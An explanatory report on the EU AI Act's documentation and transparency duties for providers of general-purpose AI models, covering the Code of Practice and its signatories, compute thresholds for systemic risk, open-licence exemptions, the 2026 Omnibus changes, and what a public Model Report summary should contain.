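# Transparency duties of general-purpose AI model providers in the EU: public summaries and information for companies that build on the models

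## Who must tell whom what under the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral make and that many other firms build into their own products.

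Chapter V requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep a written record of each model and share parts of it. Regulators may ask for nearly all of the record, companies that build on the model have a right to a smaller part, and the public gets a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. For the most capable models, the Code also commits signatories to publish summaries of their risk assessments under certain conditions.

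### From the model to the user

A small software firm might sell dental practices an assistant that answers patients' messages and books appointments. The firm cannot afford to train its own language model, so it pays a model company for access. It sends each patient's message to the model with some instructions and shows the reply under its own brand. The chain runs from the model company to the software firm, then to the dental practice and the patient.

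The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions, which include a term for everyone in this chain except the patient. A *provider* is any person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. The model company and the software firm are both providers, one of its model and the other of its product. The Act distinguishes the software firm as a *downstream provider*, meaning a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. Lawyers discussing Chapter V usually mean the model company when they say "provider" alone. The dental practice is a *deployer* because it uses the product under its own authority in the course of its work.

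One company can hold two of these roles. A downstream provider can integrate its own model or someone else's, so OpenAI is both the provider of its GPT models and the downstream provider of ChatGPT. The duties also apply to a company that offers its model only as part of a product. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market once its maker has built it into a product and put that product on the market, with a narrow exception for some purely internal uses.

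A model is "general-purpose" if it displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems, regardless of how its maker distributes it. The language model behind the dental assistant qualifies because it could also write a sonnet or debug a website, while a network that only recognises road signs does not. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not reached the market.

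*Systemic risk* legally means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. If a model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, every product built on it, including the dental assistant, may be able to do the same unless someone along the chain blocks it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

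The standard for classifying a model as having systemic risk changes as models improve. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, though in practice the classification depends largely on a threshold of training compute. When the Code came out in July 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. All three companies have since released much stronger models.

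The software firm can send messages to the model and read the replies, but it cannot see what data the model learned from, which tests the model company ran, or why the model declines some requests about medication and answers others. It still has legal duties of its own, including one since August 2026 to make sure patients know they are writing to a machine. The documentation rules exist largely because such firms lack this information. Under Article 53, the documents must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act.

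### Three audiences and their documents

Article 53 contains the core duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The table shows which document goes to which reader.

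| Reader | Document | Who owes it | Legal source | How the reader gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation (for signatories of the Code, the Model Documentation) | Every provider, apart from some open-source ones | Article 53(1)(a); Annex XI | On request |
| AI Office | Framework and Model Report | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Safety and Security Chapter of the Code, as a way of meeting Article 55 and Annex XI, Section 2 | The signatory sends them unprompted |
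| Downstream providers | Information and documentation for integrating the model | Every provider, apart from some open-source ones | Article 53(1)(b); Annex XII | The provider makes it available |
| The public | Training content summary | Every provider | Article 53(1)(d) | The provider publishes it |
| The public | Public summary and Framework summary | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, under conditions | Safety and Security Chapter of the Code, Measure 10.2 | The signatory publishes them if the conditions hold |

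The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and legally any reference to it is a reference to the Commission. It is entitled to more information than any other recipient. Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and the provider must keep all of it ready for the Office to request. National authorities are also entitled to this documentation, but must go through the Office if the provider has signed the Code. Under the Code's *Model Documentation Form*, the template signatories use to record this information, every request comes from the Office, either on its own initiative or at a national authority's request. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request.

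For the most capable models, the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office two documents without waiting for a request. The Framework is a signatory's standing document on how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and the Model Report applies that Framework to one model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the deadlines. The signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the complete, unredacted text. The Model Report must arrive before the model's release. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves to the Safety and Security Chapter the extra documentation in Section 2 of Annex XI, which only providers of models with systemic risk owe.

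Downstream providers are entitled to less information than regulators. Annex XII sets a minimum list of what they must receive, which is shorter than the regulators' list, and Article 53(1)(b) lets the model company protect its trade secrets and intellectual property when supplying it. Regulators may see trade secrets but must keep them confidential. Downstream providers do not, however, depend on the AI Office to request information for them. The Form marks the intended reader of each item, and signatories should make the downstream items available without waiting for a request. Signatories must also publish contact details for anyone who needs more, and supply what a downstream provider needs within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay.

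The difference between the Act and the Code matters most for the public. The only document that Article 53 requires every provider to publish is the training content summary, which follows a template from the AI Office. This duty applies even to providers of open-source models, whom Article 53(2) exempts from most of the paperwork if their models carry no systemic risk. The summary covers only data, so anyone who wants to know how often the model is wrong, or whether it can help somebody break into a network, will have to look elsewhere.

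Articles 53 and 55 do not require providers to publish information about a model's capabilities, risks or mitigations. Providers must document what a model can do and, if it carries systemic risk, how dangerous it might be and what they have done about it, but this documentation is for regulators and, in part, for customers. The commitment to tell the public about risks and mitigations comes only from the Code, and it applies only to companies that have signed the Safety and Security Chapter and only to their models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish high-level summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risk, but they need not do so for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Signatories make the first judgement about whether publication is needed, which gives them considerable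 discretion. The Code also encourages signatories to publish their Model Documentation but does not require it.

So a model company that publishes a long account of a new model's abilities and dangers on its website may have no legal duty to do so. It may be keeping a promise under the Code, or it may simply have decided to publish. Readers usually cannot tell which from the document itself, and this matters because the company can withdraw a voluntary publication whenever it likes.

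### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, any provider can use the Transparency and Copyright chapters to show compliance with Article 53, and the few providers of the most advanced models can use the Safety and Security chapter to show compliance with Article 55. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

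The Commission promises providers that sign the code of practice a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

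Signing the Code of Practice does not prove that a provider has obeyed the law. Even following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's text as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. By contrast, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the obligations it covers, so the regulator has to show otherwise. The Code gives no such presumption, but Article 53(4) lets providers rely on it until a harmonised standard is published.

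Companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by the Act, and so are signatories, as Kroet (2025) noted in a Euronews report on the first signatures. A non-signatory, however, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means building its own case, document by document, that it has met each duty. Like every other provider, it owes regulators the Annex XI documentation, downstream providers the Annex XII documentation and the public a training content summary, though it has not committed itself to a public summary.

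In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- from the United States and Canada, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- from Europe and elsewhere, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It has therefore made the conditional commitment to publish summaries about systemic risk, but must prove by its own means that it complies with the ordinary documentation and copyright duties.

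The list shrank from about 26 companies on 1 August 2025, by Kroet's count, to 22 in September 2026, including xAI, though the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear. Because the Safety and Security Chapter concerns so few providers, signing in practice commits most of the other 21 to the other two chapters.

The companies missing from the list of signatories matter more than the changes to it. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported at the time, and was still not on the list in September 2026. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the best-known Chinese developers, are also missing. Several of these companies release models whose weights anyone can download, and firms in Europe and America build on them. If such a model carries systemic risk, its provider must give the AI Office a full account of that risk, but has to publish only the training content summary.

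A second code, whose similar name causes confusion, covers the labelling of AI-generated images, video, audio and text and belongs to a different part of the Act. This is the code that the "more than 180 organizations" in Xinhua's July 2026 report had signed. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* puts the total at around 190. Signing this code does not affect a company's duty to document its models.

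### The dates

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113(b) of the Act. A provider that has launched a model on the EU market since then should have had the model's documentation ready and its training content summary public from the day of launch.

Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, and Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them: the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. The duties already applied during the first year, which was meant for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the rules. A provider that launched a model in, say, October 2025 without the required documents was therefore already in breach.

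Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline covers many models, including all three that artificialintelligenceact.eu named in July 2025 as examples of systemic risk. A downstream provider whose product still runs on one of these three cannot yet legally demand the Annex XII documentation, while a competitor that has moved to a 2026 model can.

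### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July. Its best-known effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus does not change model providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 and Annexes XI and XII, or the three dates above. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) likewise describes the main obligations on general-purpose models as "generally unchanged". Model companies must already supply documentation that helps downstream providers comply with the Act, but because of the delay, the downstream duties that require the most documentation, those for high-risk systems, are still a year or more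 away. Firms that build such systems therefore have time to check whether the documentation they receive is good enough.

The Omnibus makes minor changes for model providers, one of which concerns the legal standing of the Code. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the Union. Instead, the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Recital 41, part of the explanatory preamble, states that formal approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity. It adds that providers should still be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Omnibus did not update Article 53(4), which still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code.

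The Omnibus's change to Article 25(4) could matter more to firms that build on models. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus adds AI models to the supplies covered and makes breaches subject to a fine. If the dental software firm branches out into a tool for ranking job applicants, the model company will have to settle these matters with it by contract once the high-risk rules apply, in addition to providing the standard Annex XII documentation. This duty also applies to companies that release general-purpose models under an open-source licence.

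The Omnibus also changes how the AI Office and national regulators divide supervision. The Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, or by another company in its group, with some exceptions, for example in law enforcement and regulated products. The Office therefore oversees both ChatGPT and the model inside it. The national authority still supervises the dental assistant, but must go through the AI Office to see the model's technical documentation from a signatory.

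## Deciding which documents a model needs

The documents a company must write for a new model depend on whether the model is general-purpose, whether it carries systemic risk, and whether an open licence exempts the company from some of the paperwork. If the company started from someone else's model, they also depend on whether it has changed that model enough to become a provider itself. A signatory of the Safety and Security Chapter then has to decide whether it must publish anything about risk.

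Most of the tests come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from these requests that the AI Office assumes providers have already checked both the general-purpose and the systemic-risk criteria.

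### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act's definition depends on "significant generality", which nobody knows how to measure directly. The Commission therefore uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, as a stand-in. If that number exceeds 10²³ and the model can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video, the Commission considers it general-purpose. Training a model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) on a large amount of data typically takes roughly this much compute.

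The criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition, even if training it took 10²⁴ operations. A smaller model would meet the definition if it turned out to be exceptionally versatile.

For an ordinary language model, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. The factor of six is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵. Both models are general-purpose,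 with totals far above 10²³.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, training the larger model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or seven and a half weeks on 16,000 chips. The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent.

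### Does it carry systemic risk?

Nobody can compare a model with the most advanced ones before it exists, so under Article 51(2) a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities until its provider shows otherwise. The 70-billion-parameter model is below this threshold, and the 400-billion-parameter model is at more than three times the threshold.

Here the provider must count the computation used for nearly everything that made the model more capable, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If it generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used in *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Because of the last exclusion, a company could use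 10²⁶ operations to train a large internal model, distil it into a much smaller one, and sell a very capable product whose official count is below 10²⁵.

The provider must estimate the total compute before its main training run begins. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. If it expects to stay below, it must keep monitoring its compute during and after training.

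A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, since a fixed threshold can capture less advanced models as the field progresses. A 400-billion-parameter model trained with dated methods might qualify. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

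The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons still carries systemic risk in law, and the refusal training counts as mitigation. After a provider files an argument, its duties still apply until the Commission tells it that the argument has been accepted. The duties can return if the facts behind the acceptance change.

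The Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider's extra duties then begin when it learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. A model below the threshold that matches the best models, however, meets the legal definition from the start, so its provider owes the Article 55 duties even without a designation. In the Commission's reading, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission may have to find such a model by itself.

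### How good a proxy is compute?

The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter worried that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and look into thresholds based on capability.

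Recent evidence supports the opposite worry. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the training stages after the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The remaining models could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, as a reply in the same forum thread pointed out, and Anthropic may not count compute exactly as the Commission does.

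Some of the world's best models were within a factor of ten of the EU's threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then by about 2028 a company could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ in 2026. The new model would not trigger the presumption. By then it might not be among the most advanced models either, so its provider might have no extra duties under the Act's relative definition. But it could still give an attacker as much help as the 2026 model could.

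The two worries are compatible, because a fixed compute threshold can catch inefficient models that are no longer remarkable and miss efficient ones that are. One large advantage of the threshold is that a provider knows its planned compute before training starts, but learns its benchmark scores only later. Kaplan considers another measure, *pretraining loss*, which tracks how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It would also miss some capable models, because it leaves out what they gain from later reinforcement learning.

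Compute is also hard for outsiders to check, so a provider that undercounts it may never appear on the AI Office's list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

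### What an open licence excuses

The provider of a model without systemic risk may be able to omit the technical documentation for regulators and the documentation for downstream providers. If it is based outside the EU, it may also skip appointing a representative there. Such a provider still needs a copyright policy and a training content summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

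Many models that people call open would not meet the Commission's conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may ask for attribution and may place proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

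The provider also must not make money from access to the model. It may release the weights for free and sell optional support. It loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid platform, or only on a free platform that carries advertising. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it needs the data strictly for security.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission expects that information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it. A provider that claims the exemption therefore still publishes some of what it would otherwise have had to give downstream providers. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes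 the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model must provide the same documents as one that keeps them private.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt a model before they build on it. The dental software firm might *fine-tune* one, meaning train it a little further, on thousands of conversations between patients and receptionists. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission considers it one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

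For the 400-billion-parameter model, the one-third limit is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the dental firm fine-tuned that model on ten billion tokens, far more than any dental practice could supply, it would use 2.4 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the limit. It would need five trillion tokens to reach the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications qualify at present and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking". If the firm fine-tunes through the model company's own interface and never holds the weights, it may not count as the modifier.

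A modifier often cannot work out the original model's training compute because the first provider has not disclosed it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a company that knows the original figure becomes a provider after training on five trillion further tokens, while one that neither knows it nor can estimate it becomes a provider after about 80 billion. Anyone planning heavy modifications therefore has good reason to ask for the figure first.

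A company that does become a provider has to document only its modification. Its training content summary covers the data it added, and its technical documentation can supplement the original model's. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full Article 55 duties. A modifier can also create systemic risk in a model that had none. Compute already used to train weights that go into a new model counts towards the total, so a company that trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another nine trillion tokens would bring the total just over 10²⁵.

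Some model companies exclude the EU in their terms. If a company has done so clearly and another firm still builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider, even if it has not changed any of the model's parameters.

The table applies these rules to the two example models, on the assumption that the smaller one does not match the most advanced models and that the Commission has not designated it. Every provider in the table also needs a copyright policy.

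| Case | Relevant compute | Documents owed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, closed | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Technical documentation; documentation for downstream providers; training content summary |
| 70 billion parameters, qualifying open licence | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Training content summary, plus the public information that the exemption requires |
| 400 billion parameters, open or closed | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Notification; the three documents in the first row; evidence of compliance with Article 55 (for signatories, a Framework and Model Report, and possibly public summaries) |
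| The 400-billion model, fine-tuned by another firm on 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² for the modification | None as a model provider |
| The 400-billion model, trained further by another firm on 6 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁵ for the modification | The same as for the original, with the three Article 53 documents limited to the modification |

### When a signatory must publish

The word "possibly" in the table reflects a condition in Measure 10.2 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Chapter's glossary does not define "necessary", so each signatory must interpret the condition itself.

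A company that would rather not publish can read "necessary" narrowly, to mean that the risk cannot be assessed or mitigated without publication. The AI Office already receives the whole Model Report, independent evaluators test the model, and downstream providers get their own documentation. If everyone who assesses and mitigates the risk can learn what they need in private, a public document is at most useful. EU law uses "necessary" in this sense in the principle of proportionality, under which a measure is necessary only if no milder one would work as well. On this reading, the company would need to publish only in unusual cases, such as when an openly released model poses a danger and its thousands of users cannot be contacted individually.

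The broad reading relies on the measure not specifying who assesses and mitigates systemic risks. Academics, rival developers and companies further down the chain all do so, and most of them see only what is public. Other parts of the Chapter depend on such public information. Signatories must gather information from outside their own models, such as through literature reviews and studies of what competing models can do. The Chapter also lists a lack of appropriate transparency as a possible source of systemic risk, and the glossary counts all of Commitment 10, which includes Measure 10.2, among the "governance mitigations" for systemic risk.

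The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out a method for choosing between the readings. The report concerns Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, but its method also applies here. The method is to examine the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and then the purpose, taking account of proportionality and of *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect.

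The ordinary meaning of the words slightly favours the narrow reading, since "if" implies that publication will sometimes be unnecessary. The surrounding text weighs against it, because Measure 10.2 also exempts models that are no riskier than earlier ones, and that exemption would seldom be needed if publication were already rare. The exemption may only save signatories some analysis in easy cases, but that would not reconcile the narrow reading with *effet utile*. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for every model they launch under the Chapter, so if a private report were normally enough, the commitment to publish would have almost no effect.

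The Chapter's purpose also supports the broad reading, because its recitals call for interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Proportionality mostly affects how the words "insofar as" apply, and so how much a signatory publishes. The broad reading therefore looks stronger for a model that introduces new dangers than for one that only just fails to qualify for the exemption, where outsiders would learn little.

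The signatory first decides what is "necessary", and the AI Office is best placed to correct that decision. The recitals require signatories to read the Chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act, and the Commission has said that, for companies relying on the Code, it will focus on whether they follow it. Short guidance from the Office on the word "necessary" could settle the matter in practice. The Court of Justice would probably reach the question only indirectly, for example if a provider challenged a fine, and it would be interpreting Article 55 rather than the Code alone. A harmonised standard could eventually make the wording less important, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

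### Could the Code have required publication outright?

The case for having any condition rests on the legal argument that a code cannot add a duty missing from the articles it helps companies comply with. The Chapter gives Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) as the basis for Commitment 10, and neither mentions the public. Where the legislators wanted a public document, they asked for one, as they did with the training content summary.

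PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta made a broader version of this complaint when it refused to sign in July 2025. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, though it did not single out the commitment to publish. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs said that they had drafted the Code over several rounds, with feedback from companies and civil society, and had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not explain which clauses those constraints had shaped.

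The argument is right about what the articles contain, but that does not rule out a publication requirement in the Chapter. Article 55(1) does not mention independent outside evaluators, risk committees or updated reports every six months either. The Chapter includes all of these because its drafters derived them from the general duty to assess and mitigate risk, and they could have derived publication in the same way. Article 56(2) also asks for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and signing a code is voluntary.

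A duty to publish summaries without exception would still have been hard to defend, because it would apply even where a summary did not help anyone assess or reduce a risk. In those cases the duty would have no connection to Article 55, and Article 56(2) requires risk-management measures in codes to be proportionate to the risks. The drafters were stricter about outside evaluation. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The drafters could have written Measure 10.2 similarly, requiring signatories to publish by default and justify any decision not to. The Act does not seem to prevent that.

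### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

Even on the broad reading, a signatory need not publish a summary of its Model Report if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one, under the test in Appendix 2 of the Chapter.

The signatory first chooses a *safe reference model*. This can be a model that passed the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. It can also be any model that was on the market before the Chapter came out in July 2025, even if no one assessed it to the Chapter's standard. In both cases the signatory must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company knows its own models well enough. To use another company's model, it would need everything required for a full assessment, including the parameters, which in practice rules out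 most competitors' closed models.

The new model must then pass three comparisons with the reference model:

1. After identifying the systemic risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
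3. The signatory knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

Suppose a signatory has fully assessed a large model and now releases a smaller, cheaper version that does worse on every benchmark. The smaller version will probably pass. If the signatory instead releases the original model with the ability to operate a computer by itself, the benchmark scores may not change, but the model should fail the third comparison. Benchmarks also mislead when both models score close to perfect, because a tie then shows only that the test was too easy. The signatory has to leave a wide safety margin for such uncertainty.

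Allowing older reference models seems to create only a small loophole. A frontier model from late 2026 will beat anything from before July 2025 on most relevant benchmarks, so those older models cannot serve as its reference models. Companies also seem unable to use the exemption for a chain of models, each slightly riskier than the last, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment and an exempted model has skipped parts of it. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because a serious danger is discovered, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped.

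A signatory can skip the summary of its Framework only if *all* its models are similarly safe or safer, but it can skip the summary of a Model Report if the model it covers meets that standard. A company with one model that doesn't meet the standard and five that do may therefore have to publish summaries of its Framework and one Model Report, but not of the other five reports.

Measure 10.2 is unclear about whether a model must pass the test for every systemic risk or only one. It refers to passing "with regard to a systemic risk", whereas the Chapter's rule on six-monthly updates exempts only models that pass for *each* identified risk. Requiring a pass on every risk makes more sense. Otherwise, a company could avoid publishing anything about a model that was much more dangerous than its predecessor for cyberattacks because it was no more dangerous for biological weapons.

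Signatories do not have to announce when they use the exemption. If a new model appears without a public summary, an outsider cannot tell whether the model passed the test, the company judged publication unnecessary, or the company broke its commitment.

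## What a public summary should contain

Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security Chapter lets signatories decide most of what goes into their summaries. A summarised Model Report must contain "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safety and security mitigations in place. The Chapter does not define "high-level", and it sets no minimum content for the Framework summary. A signatory could try to satisfy the measure with one paragraph saying that it assessed the risks, found them acceptable and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

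That paragraph would probably fall short. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "including", and other forms of the word, as introducing a minimum that is open to further items, so the two descriptions are the least a summary must contain. The signatory has to publish "a summarised version" of the Model Report, which covers much more than those two subjects. The condition for publishing supports the same reading, since nobody outside the company can assess a risk from the word "acceptable".

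The Chapter doesn't limit how much a signatory may publish either. A signatory may deliver its Model Report to the AI Office through a public link, which would make the whole report public.

### From the Model Report to the summary

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires some, so a shorter public version takes no information away from the regulator. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list what the report must contain. The table lists the main items, with a recommendation for how to treat each in the public version. The Chapter does not sort them in this way.

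| Item in the Model Report | In the public summary | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1: capabilities, tendencies and differences from earlier models | Publish | Readers need them to interpret every later result, and users can observe most of them anyway |
| 7.1: architecture, training method and data | Shorten to a few lines | Competitors could copy the details |
| 7.1: past and expected uses, including inside the company | Publish the uses; withhold product plans | The same model is riskier in some uses than in others |
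| 7.1: versions in use and how their safeguards differ | Publish | A result for one version may not hold for another |
| 7.1: intended behaviour, refused topics and system prompt | Publish, minus wording that would help users get round a refusal | Outsiders can then tell a fault from a design choice |
| 7.2: why the risks are acceptable, with safety margins | Shorten to the main argument | The full justification may rest on sensitive test details |
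| 7.2: conditions that would undo that judgement | Publish | Outsiders may notice them before the company does |
| 7.2: how the company decided to proceed, and whom it consulted | Publish | This gives an attacker nothing |
| 7.3: risk scenarios and modelling | Shorten to the attacker, the target and the harm | A step-by-step scenario could serve as a plan |
| 7.3: risk estimates with mitigations and without them | Publish both | The gap shows how much depends on the mitigations |
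| 7.3: evaluation results and methods | Publish the results behind each conclusion; shorten the methods | Readers need enough to judge the test, but could not use every setting |
| 7.3: at least five random inputs and outputs per evaluation | Publish for harmless tasks; redact or withhold for dangerous ones | An answer about a pathogen may itself be dangerous |
| 7.3: access, time and other resources that evaluators had | Publish | A hurried test can make a model look safer than it is |
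| 7.3: any reliance on the "similarly safe or safer" test | Publish, with the name of the reference model | Readers learn which risks received less testing |
| 7.3: safety mitigations and their limitations | Publish the types, test results and known weaknesses; withhold settings and working bypasses | Attackers gain from the settings, while everyone else needs the results |
| 7.3: security goal and security measures | Publish the goal; shorten the measures | A detailed account would help a thief plan |
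| 7.3: development plans for the next six months | Publish expected changes in risk; withhold techniques | Techniques are commercially valuable |
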